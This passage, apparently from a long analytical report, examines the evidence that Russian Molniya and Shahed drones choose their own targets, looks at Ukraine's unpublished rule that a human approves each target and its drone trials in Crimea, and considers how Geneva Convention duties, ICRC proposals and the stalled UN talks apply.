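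Bondar told Kramer that the strike was the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone "outfitted with such a system", which is consistent with both possibilities. The evidence doesn't fully support the title of Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026).

### What the wreckage can prove

Meduza sets out the main reasons why Ukrainian investigators believe that the drones flew and chose targets without a pilot.

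| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for contact with an operator | Nobody steered the drone after launch | Whether it was looking for an object or flying to a fixed point |
| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | None was sending video to a pilot | The same |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin modules | The drones could run recognition software | What software they ran |
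| Stored images of the terrain | The drones navigated by camera | How they chose what to hit |
| Readable code showing types of target | The software could pick out objects of those types | Whether it had picked one before the crash |

Together, the first two findings make a good case against remote control. An antenna might burn or break off in a crash, but a pilot flying by video would need the drone to transmit, and none of the drones in the group did. The findings don't rule out that the drones simply flew to coordinates.

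Bondar told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. The module seems to be weaker evidence than the code, because it could be used to match pictures of the ground, hold a lock that a pilot had set, or search for a target. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that many companies developing AI for military use, including Helsing and Skydio, build on Jetson computers. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence also found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile.

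A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, though, perhaps as much as the original Molniya. Russia would be unlikely to pay that for a drone that only had to hold a course.

The evidence about target selection comes from the drone's code. A neural network consists mostly of numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules, but the program around it usually names the objects it can detect and specifies what to do when it detects one. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the code showed which types of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. As with TFL-1, the objects it could recognise and the objects it would attack could be separate lists. None of the accounts reproduces the code, so outsiders can't tell which list the officials saw.

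Everyone who examined the drones is Ukrainian, and Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russia kills civilians with autonomous drones that contain American chips. That is a reason to want a second examination, but it doesn't mean the first was dishonest.

Only a small part of the story has outside confirmation. The investigators showed reporters the wreckage of two drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

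Accounts also differ about where the readable data came from. Kramer's officials spoke of the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", while The Insider describes modules from the wreckage of other Russian drones. Some of the Molniyas failed to explode and stayed mostly intact, and data would survive more easily in those. If the code came from one of them, investigators inferred what the fatal drone was programmed to do from the code of a similar drone. That inference is reasonable if both drones came from the same group, but less so if they were launched weeks apart, because engineers running a trial keep changing the software.

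Russian media have reported openly on the drone. On 1 July Life.ru, a site that receives funding from Russia's digital ministry, presented the Molniya without an antenna as progress by the Russian defence industry. It called the target a Ukrainian military site, whereas BlackSeaNews had written only of a site in Ukraine. On 4 September, eleven days after Kramer's investigation, Lenta.ru reported Beskrestnov's statement that Russian forces were actively using "smart" Molniyas, without disputing it or mentioning the three deaths.

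Both articles repeat the same Ukrainian adviser, so neither is an official admission or independent confirmation. Meduza and The Insider quote no Russian official on the strike in their summaries of the investigation.

### When the limits work and civilians are still the target

According to Ukrainian investigators, people decided to attack a petrol station in a city and included propane tanks among the objects the software was to look for. The software had to find the station, pick out a tank or something similar, and steer into it. By their account, Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, overstated the software's role when he told Kramer that "Machines are making decisions to strike."

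Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone more soberly, as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Training in virtual reality presumably means developers used computer-generated scenes, which can show a tank from any angle and in any light without real footage, though someone still had to choose which objects to include.

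This drone therefore had two of the limits that could constrain a drone after it loses its link. It was limited to a smaller area than the Hornet's stretch of road and to a narrower target class than "vehicles". With the Hornet and TFL-1, the danger was that a drone would strike something outside such limits.

If the drone always found the right station to within a metre and its software never confused a propane tank with anything else, its share of wrong marks, the measure used in the TFL-1 example, would be zero. It would still attack a civilian petrol station every time. Better software would make such an attack worse. If the drone had got round the building on 6 July, it might have hit a propane tank close to anyone filling a car.

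A petrol station can become a lawful target if an army fuels its vehicles there and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Even then, the attacker has to weigh the likely civilian deaths against that advantage. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions any military use of this station. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia aimed its test drones at pumps and propane tanks, but also at military recruitment centres. A recruitment centre is much easier to justify as a target, although there may be passers-by outside. The same drone model could be used to strike one, with a different destination and target object loaded before launch.

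Kramer writes that it isn't clear why Russia chose petrol stations for the tests. They may have been convenient, since a station is easy to find on a map and its tanks don't move. The people who launched the drone could also tell from a fire that it had arrived, which matters when the drone sends back no video. But the station may also have been a target in its own right. BlackSeaNews notes that Beskrestnov had also said Russia was burning down Ukrainian petrol stations en masse with Shahed drones.

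Nobody could call off the strike after launch because the drone had no antenna. If a drone loses its link only near the target, its operator can override it for most of the flight. Bondar gives the first Molniya model a range of 30 to 40 kilometres. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a 30-kilometre flight takes 18 minutes, almost 11 times as long as Underdog's 100-second attack. In that time, most of the drivers at the pumps at launch would have left and others would have taken their place.

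The people who set the Molniya's destination should have expected civilians at a city petrol station at most hours of the day, whereas the planners of Operation Spiderweb could expect few beside a parked bomber. No account mentions a timer on the Molniya or a rule to break off the attack if its camera detected people.

Kramer reports that some experts argue future weapons should be required to carry AI, because a weapon with machine vision may be able to avoid a mistake that a shell can't. The Molniya's camera and computer could probably have checked for people near the tank. The strike doesn't refute the experts' argument, but it shows how much depends on what the programmers want, since a drone can use a network that detects people either to avoid them or to find them.

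### What readable code offers an investigator

After an ordinary strike, investigators can often use the crater, fragments and any serial numbers to work out what kind of weapon it was and where it came from. It is much harder to establish what the attacker meant to hit. If a shell or missile hits a house, the army that fired it can say that it was aiming at a barracks down the road, or that air defences knocked the missile off course.

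On 6 July the drone hit a building beside the petrol station, so an investigator with only the crater to examine might well have concluded that the building was the target. Stored terrain images can show the planned route and the area where it was meant to end. If the route ends at a petrol station and the drone was programmed to attack propane tanks, it is very hard to argue that it was heading for a barracks and missed.

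Investigators could also experiment on an intact module by feeding its software pictures or simulated flights and seeing what it accepts as a target. They could show it a water tank, a propane tank with a family beside it, or a bus. Nobody has published a test like this for TFL-1's armour mode. Such tests would answer questions that reading the code can't, because the numbers inside a network don't show why it selects one object over another.

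Comparing modules from several attacks could be just as useful. If drones that hit a petrol station and a recruitment centre carried the same files, that would point to one developer. A change in the target list between May and July would show that somebody had edited it, and file names or dates might help identify who. The weapon itself may carry a record, if it survives the explosion, whereas Small Wars Journal described an attack without a link as leaving no video and no log.

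But an unencrypted module is easy to alter as well as read. A court would want a copy of the data made soon after recovery, a record of everyone who had handled the module, and an examination by experts from outside Ukraine. Even authentic code wouldn't show which officer loaded the destination.

A log of the drone's last seconds would be the most valuable file, because it could show whether the software had marked a tank before the drone hit the wall, but none of the accounts mentions one. Russian engineers could respond to the news coverage by encrypting the next batch.

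### From the first trials to Kyiv

Ukrainian units first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June 2026, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026). The article says Russian forces typically launched up to ten at various times of day, and that preliminary evidence points to the 50th Separate Unmanned Systems Brigade as the unit responsible. It reads partly like an advertisement for the interceptor drones used, but several Ukrainian units vouch for the interceptions.

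*Kremlin Employing AI-Controlled Attack, Recce Drones Over Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) also describes these Molniyas as hard to detect. Many drone detectors work by picking up radio signals, which these drones don't transmit, and Zakharchenko warns that the new model may get past them. Removing the antenna therefore protects the drone from jamming and also removes a warning that might have sent someone into a shelter.

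On 3 July Zakharchenko reported that Russia had begun using the autonomous version on a mass scale in the region, but the other figures suggest more limited use. Ten drones a day would be about 300 a month, roughly a seventh of the 2,200 Molniya-2 launches that Bondar gives for September 2025. In late August Kramer still called the system experimental. The mass use that Zakharchenko reported may have been frequent trials in one region.

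Reports from the following months often fail to distinguish between several abilities. The Lenta.ru article's headline claim is that Molniyas can search for targets by themselves, but its quotes from Beskrestnov are about navigation. He explains that the drone doesn't need satellite signals because it can orient itself visually. The article also says that Russian forces load the drones with the parameters of particular buildings and vehicles. If those parameters describe one specific building, a person has already chosen the target and the software only has to recognise it, whereas if they describe a type of building, the software selects which one to attack.

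A November 2026 study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian outlet AIN distinguishes between these abilities. It says Russia uses drones and missiles that navigate without satellites, and ones that lock onto targets automatically and continue after losing contact with their operator. It cites Ukrainian intelligence for weapons that search for and choose their own targets. Navigating by images is the oldest of these abilities, and American Tomahawk cruise missiles already did it in the 1980s.

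Most of what is known about the Shahed, the long-range drone that Russia builds as the Geran, concerns navigation and locking. The image matching Murdoch described in October, for example, is for navigation.

The "Geran Seeker" recognises and locks onto targets automatically, which BlackSeaNews reports lets it finish an attack if it loses its link with the operator. In September, according to the Ukrainian outlet DSnews.ua, Beskrestnov said that in perfect visibility it could lock onto a locomotive or one house among others from 5 to 6 kilometres away, and onto a ship at sea, a shopping centre or a large warehouse from 10 kilometres.

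At an assumed 180 kilometres an hour, the drone would need 100 to 120 seconds to reach the house and 200 seconds to reach the shopping centre. Beskrestnov's explanation doesn't make clear whether an operator or the software picks the house. If an operator does, this is the familiar target lock, but from several times as far away as FPV drones manage. If the software does, a target class of "house" would include most of a city.

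Earlier claims about Shaheds have the same problem. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* relays a Ukrainian official's 2025 claim that a version called the MS001 identifies targets on its own. Analysts cited in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* described a Shahed with the same Nvidia module as using machine vision for terminal guidance, much like the seeker in a missile. The official may have meant that the drone only recognises objects, or that it also attacks them without approval.

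Russia has not moved steadily towards autonomy with these drones either. In July 2026, the month of the petrol station strike, RBC-Ukraine reported that Russia was increasingly using pilots to fly Shaheds remotely, in single, complicated attacks instead of massed ones. This suggests that pilots are still useful when the link works.

Much of this reporting also comes from one man, Beskrestnov. He is the source for the Molniya without an antenna, the "smart" Molniyas, the Seeker's lock distances and the Gerans that navigate by map. He has unusual access to wreckage and a good record of spotting new equipment early, but articles that quote him do not independently confirm one another.

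He also made the latest claim. On 2 December 2026, after a day of drone attacks on Kyiv, he wrote that one jamming system protected the capital from satellite-guided Shaheds and another from radio-controlled ones. He said the drones still getting through were autonomous and were hitting the city practically "at random" (UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*).

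The phrase "at random" doesn't fit well with software that picks out the targets its makers want. It would fit a drone that navigates by pictures, arrives some distance from its target and hits whatever is below, or one whose recognition software locks onto the wrong building. Beskrestnov doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities in his post, and as an adviser on defence technology he has some reason to stress that the jamming works. The attacks that day killed at least nine people and injured 49, but UNITED24 Media does not report how many of the drones were autonomous or which of them caused the deaths.

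## Ukraine's rule that a human chooses the target, and the trials that go beyond it

Ukraine accuses Russia of letting machines choose what to hit, and says that a human operator makes the final decision on its own drones' targets. But nobody has published the text of such a rule, and press descriptions differ on what it forbids. In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had just dismissed as defence minister, said that Ukraine had tested a drone in Crimea that picks its own targets without a radio link. Either the trials were an exception to the rule, or the rule allows more than it seems to.

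### A ban without a published text

Most reports of a ban go back to the embassy event in London where Kokhanovskyy described the Chasiv Yar test. Ars Technica's *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that representatives of defence companies, which sell weapons to the ministry but don't write its rules, told New Scientist at the event that the government bans AI in the final stage of intercepting a target.

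Later articles word the ban differently. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, while Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* attributes the rule to the defence ministry and says it requires people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. It also says that Ukraine has "no official policy or framework" for deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the ministry has an internal rule but no public policy. None of the articles gives the rule's date, number or signatory.

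The form of the rule determines who can change it. Parliament would have to amend a law, whereas a minister could probably change a ministry rule with a signature. The rule seems unlikely to be a law, because CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had no legal definition of autonomy, and a law could hardly ban something without defining it. It could be a military order, but the available statements describe only what individual units do. A Ukrainian commander told New Scientist that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems in which people make the crucial decisions, but he was describing his unit's practice and, in Ars Technica's account, cited no order. The Azov officer who described the Hornet likewise spoke of the corps' own policy.

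The evidence best fits a ban imposed as a condition for buying weapons, though this is only an inference from who talked about it. Manufacturers would hear about such a condition when they tried to sell to the ministry, which would explain why it was company representatives who knew about the ban. Tom's Hardware adds that the government was already discussing with defence companies how to loosen the rules. A purchase condition would bind manufacturers but not necessarily soldiers, and Azov's soldiers had already altered the engines and radios of their Hornets.

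Whatever its form, the rule seems to have had some effect, since Kokhanovskyy says existing restrictions ended the project behind the 2024 test. If the ministry had already introduced those restrictions by the time of the test, they did not prevent it.

### Four things the ban could mean

The ban on AI in the final stage must be narrower than it sounds, because taken literally it would outlaw Underdog, TFL-1 and most of the other guidance modules that Ukrainian units use openly. UNITED24 Media itself cites a May 2026 report by the British military broadcaster Forces News that Ukrainian drones lock onto vehicles or people in the last few hundred metres and continue the strike under jamming.

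| Possible meaning | What it would forbid | Does it fit what Ukraine does? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the final approach | Every target lock | No |
| No attack on an object that a person has not approved | Machine-selected attacks of any kind | Fits most strikes, but probably not the Crimea trials |
| No machine selection of people | Software choosing a soldier to kill | Fits, and leaves software free to choose trucks and radars |
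| No interception without a person's approval | Fully automatic air defence | Fits, but does not cover strike drones at all |

Most readers would assume the second meaning, and it agrees with the ministry's public statements. But the word "interception" suggests the fourth. Soldiers normally use it for shooting down something in the air, and Kokhanovskyy was promoting a battery of interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. Such a battery looks designed to comply with a rule about the final stage of interception. The company representatives may have been describing a rule for air defence, which journalists then applied to all drones. Or New Scientist may have used "interception" loosely, to mean a strike.

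The difference matters greatly to people in occupied territory. Under the second meaning, a drone that loses its link before anyone has approved a truck must not attack. Under the third, it may attack the truck even if there are people inside, and under the fourth, the ban doesn't apply to it.

### What 95 percent automation leaves to a person

A human can still choose the target when most of an interception is automated. As minister, Fedorov said that a Ukrainian company had automated 95 percent of the process of intercepting a Shahed. Varenikova (2026), in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*, identifies the company as the start-up MaXon. An operator selects the target and authorises the attack, and the system then guides the interceptor towards the Shahed, identifies it and homes in.

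Fedorov did not explain what the 95 percent counts. It could be steps, minutes or tasks the operator used to do by hand, but the remaining 5 percent includes the decision to attack. The percentage of work automated does not show whether a person makes that decision, because a system that automates only half the work could still include it.

It also matters when the human approves the attack. MaXon's operator does so before the interceptor has identified anything with its own sensors. If a Ukrainian drone is flying where the interceptor expects a Shahed, the software has to distinguish between them. With the P1-Sun Long, an interceptor from the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, the pilot sees the target before giving the final order. In a test that Varenikova watched, the software marked a replica Shahed with a green square long before the pilot could have seen it. The pilot flew closer until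 he could make out its shape, ordered the drone to follow it and let go of the controls. When the drone was near enough to hit, he pressed a button to attack.

The LITAVR, from the Ukrainian company F-Drones, is closer to an ordinary FPV drone. Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works on LITAVR* reports that it can lock onto a target from up to 2 kilometres away. The operator confirms the target by eye and presses "Intercept", and the drone then flies at it by itself. The pilot can still control the thrust and detonate the drone remotely.

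The pilot therefore has two ways to break off an attack, and probably enough time to use them. The LITAVR can reach 300 kilometres an hour, so at top speed it needs a minute to close a 2-kilometre gap when chasing a Shahed flying at 180, and 15 seconds when approaching one head-on. Both controls require a link, but an interceptor's link is more likely to last than an FPV drone's. The interceptor flies high over Ukrainian territory, away from most Russian jammers and from hills that would block the signal, whereas an FPV drone dives towards a jammer.

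Mistakes are also less dangerous in the air. A Shahed carries no crew, and there are far fewer bystanders in the sky than on a road, although debris can still fall on a house. A government could reasonably let software choose which Shahed to attack and still forbid it to choose which truck.

But the same companies are working on both. SkyFall was testing interceptors that would launch automatically when radar detected an attack, as well as software that finds people. In the forest where Varenikova watched the interceptor, SkyFall's staff walked around a clearing pretending to be Russian soldiers. A drone's software found one of them, locked onto him and waited for the pilot to order a strike or tell it to stand down.

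Varenikova concludes that human confirmation is now an ethical limit and no longer a technological one, although telling friendly soldiers from enemy ones remains hard. The trial in the clearing only partly supports the first claim, since finding a colleague walking around is much easier than finding a hidden soldier. But if the software already locks on by itself, a developer would need to change very little to make it attack without waiting for confirmation. Soldiers at the front have a strong reason to ask for that change, because a drone that waits is useless once jamming cuts the link.

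### From identifying targets to choosing them

Senior officials argued openly for more autonomy in spring 2026. On 23 April Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, said that both armies had got about as much as they could from existing ways of controlling drones, and that building more drones would no longer solve the problem. He called for autonomous systems that can identify targets independently (Mazurenko, 2026, *Head of Zelenskyy's Office reveals Ukraine is preparing technological "presents" for Russians*). The official account, the President of Ukraine's *Kyrylo Budanov Discussed Negotiations, Drone Technologies, and the Impact of Ukrainian Strikes* (2026), adds that Ukraine had already developed such drones and needed to produce them at scale. In May, RBC-Ukraine reported that he called wars between "smart" autonomous drones inevitable.

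Budanov spoke of identifying targets, and TFL-1 and SkyFall's interceptor already do that while leaving the decision to a pilot. In an interview at the Kyiv Security Forum that day, he also asked for new technology to transmit control signals, which he would need less if he wanted to remove the pilot from every attack. His statement is weak evidence of a decision to let software choose targets, though he didn't promise that a person would choose them.

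Fedorov went further. Kramer's *Enter the killer robots* quotes him in May as saying that "Autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and that countries that have them will be safe. He wanted machines to take over as much of the fighting as possible, including, someday, some decisions to kill. He thought the risks were lower than critics believed, and his aides said the technology mostly identified military equipment, not soldiers.

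The word "mostly" matters there because the ministry's library of more than 5 million annotated battlefield videos includes footage of people running or hiding as a drone approaches. Developers could use it to teach software to find soldiers, and possibly to recognise one who has stopped fighting.

People who build or fly these drones were less confident than the minister. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, based on more than a dozen interviews in spring 2026, identified no weapon that could reliably navigate and then find, choose and strike a target without a pilot. A developer for the National Guard, call sign Walrus, said both sides had the capability but did not use it widely, and expected that to change within 18 months. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests the software regularly failed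 to spot targets that good pilots could see, including Russian tanks like those in its training footage.

### The trials in Crimea

Fedorov said that Ukraine had tested an AI weapon in strikes in occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, describes the weapon as a drone that chooses targets autonomously, with no radio connection to a pilot. It was still being tested on 30 July, when Fedorov listed it among the technologies he might work on in the private sector.

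Little else is publicly known. Nobody has said when the strikes took place, how many drones flew, what they hit or who approved the trials, or published a search area, target class or time limit. "Crimea" alone is too broad to serve as a limit, since the peninsula covers about 27,000 square kilometres and has around two million residents.

Fedorov is a fairly good source for the existence of the trials, because he had run the ministry for the previous six months. But he had also just told a reporter that he might join a company developing the weapon, which gave him a reason to make it sound advanced. Meduza notes that nobody has reported any deaths from these strikes. That is only weak evidence that nobody died, because a drone without a link sends no pictures back and Russian authorities control what people in Crimea can report.

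The trials might still comply with a rule that a human chooses the target, if "target" can mean a site rather than a specific object. Planners may have picked a Russian air base or a radar site and left the software to find the radar, much as the ministry described in June. Both Fedorov and the ministry would then have been telling the truth.

But Ukrainian investigators describe the Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in the same way. They say people chose the petrol station and software chose what to hit there, and Ukraine calls that drone autonomous. Choosing a radar site is morally and legally very different from choosing a petrol station, but people and software divide the decisions the same way in both cases, so if Russia's use counts as machine selection, Ukraine's does too.

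Alternatively, software may have looked for vehicles along a road and attacked the first one it recognised. That would break the rule as most people understand it, unless the ministry had made an exception for trials.

No public source shows whether the trials have since expanded, continued or stopped. The ministry's web page on smart weapons repeated in August, after Fedorov had left, that a human makes the final decision, so the official position has not visibly changed. Strikes on Crimea continued. In PBS's *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea is just getting started* (2026), Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, calls the recent attacks the first phase of a campaign to make the peninsula useless to the Russian army. He says his forces could hit seven times as many military targets there if Western money arrived faster. More strikes would give Ukraine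 more chances to test the new drone.

Fedorov has moved into the arms business. *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative in latest move* (Farrell, 2026) reports that he announced an investment fund at the end of August, and then a defence company whose first investors include Alex Karp, the head of the data analysis firm Palantir. In September he presented an "Army of Robots", which aims to have a humanoid robot kill an enemy soldier within six months. According to its promotional video, people will control the robots from a safe distance. Farrell's report doesn't mention the Crimea drone.

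### Whether survival requires machines that choose

The case for autonomy starts with the danger to Ukrainian soldiers. Fedorov told Kramer he was "absolutely convinced that robots and drones should be doing the fighting wherever possible" because that preserves soldiers' lives. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and Walrus points out that with autonomous drones, one operator could attack several targets at once. Crews could also launch from farther away, which matters because Rubicon, a Russian drone unit, hunts Ukrainian pilots.

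People who hold this view believe that a Ukrainian promise to keep a human in every decision would lead to more Ukrainian deaths, while Russia makes no such sacrifice. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can, and that this will always clash to some extent with international law.

These are strong arguments for drones, remote control and target lock, but weaker ones for letting software choose targets. Fedorov says that drones cause about 95 percent of Russian casualties along the front. If so, Ukraine caused nearly all of those casualties with people choosing the targets. Machine selection helps only when a drone has to find a new target after losing its link, or when there are more targets than operators. Those situations may become common, and Budanov argued that more of the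 same drones won't be enough. But a general appeal to survival doesn't show how much machine selection would add, especially while the software misses tanks that pilots can see.

The resistance extends beyond human rights groups. Some Ukrainian commanders regard Fedorov's plans as out of touch with trench warfare, and sources told Euromaidan Press that many Ukrainians worry about drones attacking their own side. Zelensky warned the UN General Assembly in September 2025, in a speech Varenikova quotes, that drones would soon be "targeting people all by themselves" and that even small terrorist groups would use them.

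Campaigners object that letting machines select targets puts civilians at risk and lets an algorithm decide who dies. Nicole van Rooijen, head of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, said in November that armies were already deploying the technology and that every delay in agreeing on binding law endangered civilians.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the laws of war govern human decisions, but learning software reacts to countless features of its surroundings in ways its users often can't explain, so new rules need to reach beyond what any individual intended. If an officer launches a well-tested drone at a military convoy in good faith and it hits a bus, the state may owe compensation. But a war crimes conviction usually requires proof of intent or something close to it, and nobody intended to hit the bus. Small Wars Journal lists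 the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state as possible culprits, and warns that it is unclear which of them would answer for the attack.

The usual reply is that a commander is responsible for choosing the weapon. An officer who releases a drone without knowing what it will attack has made a reckless decision, which the law can judge. This argument is strong when the risk is obvious, as with a drone that attacks anything in an area where people live, but weaker when tests suggested a small risk and the drone hit a bus in one of the rare failures.

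Hoskins also rejects the other side's favourite safeguard, the human in the loop, as a "nonsensical argument", because operators come under constant pressure to defer to faster software. If he is right, Ukraine's rule protects people less than intended. But his objection is a better reason to give operators more time and fewer drones than to take humans out of the loop, since even a pilot who catches half of the software's mistakes prevents some deaths.

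### Distinction and precaution

The two legal duties most relevant to a drone that chooses its own target are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds Ukraine and Russia.

The duty of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. It also requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. The same goes for things that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools.

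Software represents doubt by giving each object a confidence score. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that the company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. If that figure is the probability of being right, a drone that attacked at exactly 80 percent would be wrong one time in five. The treaty doesn't specify a percentage that removes doubt, and a human pilot could rarely give one either. But an unsure pilot can wait or ask a reconnaissance crew, whereas someone has to set the software's threshold before launch, for every object the drone will meet.

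The duty of precaution applies to the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must verify the target and choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians as far as is feasible. They must call off an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military advantage. An army must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection.

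Nobody can cancel an attack by a drone that has no link to its operator. The law requires only feasible precautions, so this does not make every such drone illegal, just as it does not make every artillery shell illegal, but it makes the earlier choice of weapon more important. Suppose a unit wants to hit a truck 15 kilometres away on a road that villagers use, and has both a fibre-optic drone and an autonomous one ready. The pilot of the fibre-optic drone can watch the target and turn away until the last second. If that drone is about as likely to succeed, the unit would find it hard to justify using the autonomous one. At 150 kilometres, which is beyond the reach of any cable, the unit would instead have to compare the autonomous drone with a satellite-linked drone, a missile or no attack.

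Jamming is therefore a reason for using an autonomous drone, but it doesn't excuse the planners from checking beforehand.

### The limits that the Red Cross proposes

In 2021, the ICRC proposed specific limits based on these duties. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would restrict the types of target and the duration, area and scale of their use. It would also confine them to places without civilians and require human supervisors who can intervene and switch them off in time. A 2023 report by the expert group in the UN talks lists similar restrictions on target type, duration, area and scale.

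| Proposed limit | Mid-range drones, as Ukraine's ministry describes them | Drone tested in Crimea |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Trained to recognise particular equipment; no list of permitted targets | Not public |
| Duration | No published time limit | Not public |
| Area | A designated square of unpublished size | Crimea; nothing narrower published |
| Scale | One strike per drone; number of drones not public | Not mass-produced in July 2026 |
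| Human supervision | An operator makes the final decision, according to the ministry | No radio connection to a pilot |

The ICRC's first proposed restriction would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks or air-defence launchers, which is narrower than allowing all military targets. A civilian lorry carrying fuel for the Russian army may be a lawful target because of how the army uses it, but a drone can't determine that from the lorry's shape. Under the ICRC's proposal, a person would have to choose it. That would protect other lorries on the roads to Crimea, but it would also remove many of the targets that make these drones useful there.

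A strike drone destroys itself in its only attack, so a limit on scale is meaningful only if it covers the number of drones an army launches. With the stricter invented setting in the TFL-1 example, one mark in eight was wrong. At that rate, eight attacks would hit one wrong vehicle on average, and 800 would hit 100, so it matters whether the Crimea drone has gone into mass production since July.

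The supervision requirement is the hardest to reconcile with this war. A strict reading rules out any target-selecting drone that keeps attacking after losing its link, but armies want such drones to keep attacking when jammed. A more lenient reading might accept a drone that switches itself off after a few minutes. Ukraine could satisfy that with a timer, but it has not said whether the drone in Crimea had one. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told UNITED24 Media that there was clearly a need for clarity.

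The proposed ban on targeting people would have outlawed the Chasiv Yar test if the software did pick out soldiers. It would not have covered SkyFall's exercise with Forest, because the drone waited for a pilot's order.

### Russia's objections and the decision in Geneva

Russia has long maintained that no new law is necessary. The Moscow Times (2018) relayed a Kommersant report that Russia considered existing law applicable to autonomous weapons and saw no need to adapt it to weapons "that do not exist yet". At the time, Russia reportedly preferred a French and German plan for a political declaration on human control. By 2026 Russia was launching drones that, according to Ukraine, chose their own targets, so it could no longer argue that such weapons did not exist. Its claim that existing law applies is more serious, since distinction and precaution do apply to these drones. The dispute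 is about whether such general duties are precise enough to settle questions such as how long a drone may search without a link.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular types of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them led a push to finish a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

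In September, UNN reported that the United States and Russia had weakened the draft rules on autonomous weapons so that they no longer required a person to check the target before a strike. Russia then held up the opening day of the conference in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

Løvold (2026), who plainly favours a treaty, traces the changes in wording through the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the text used the term "framework protocol", which nobody could quite explain. The majority then gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

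At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions", and its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m., the drafters had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the other two words.

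On 21 November the conference adopted the weaker mandate, under which states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They can now start drafting rules but have not settled what the rules will cover or whether they will be binding. Supporters can still argue for a binding protocol, which Russia or the United States could veto. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the result as more talks without a firm commitment. Løvold expects states that want binding law to pursue it outside the convention. They could probably agree on a treaty faster there, but it would not bind Russia unless Russia joined.

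The rule that a human chooses the target is, for now, Ukraine's own policy, and no treaty specifically requires a person to approve each target. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine has supported UN resolutions that stress the role of people in the use of force. The ministry has never published its rule, so it may not have to tell anyone if it loosens it.
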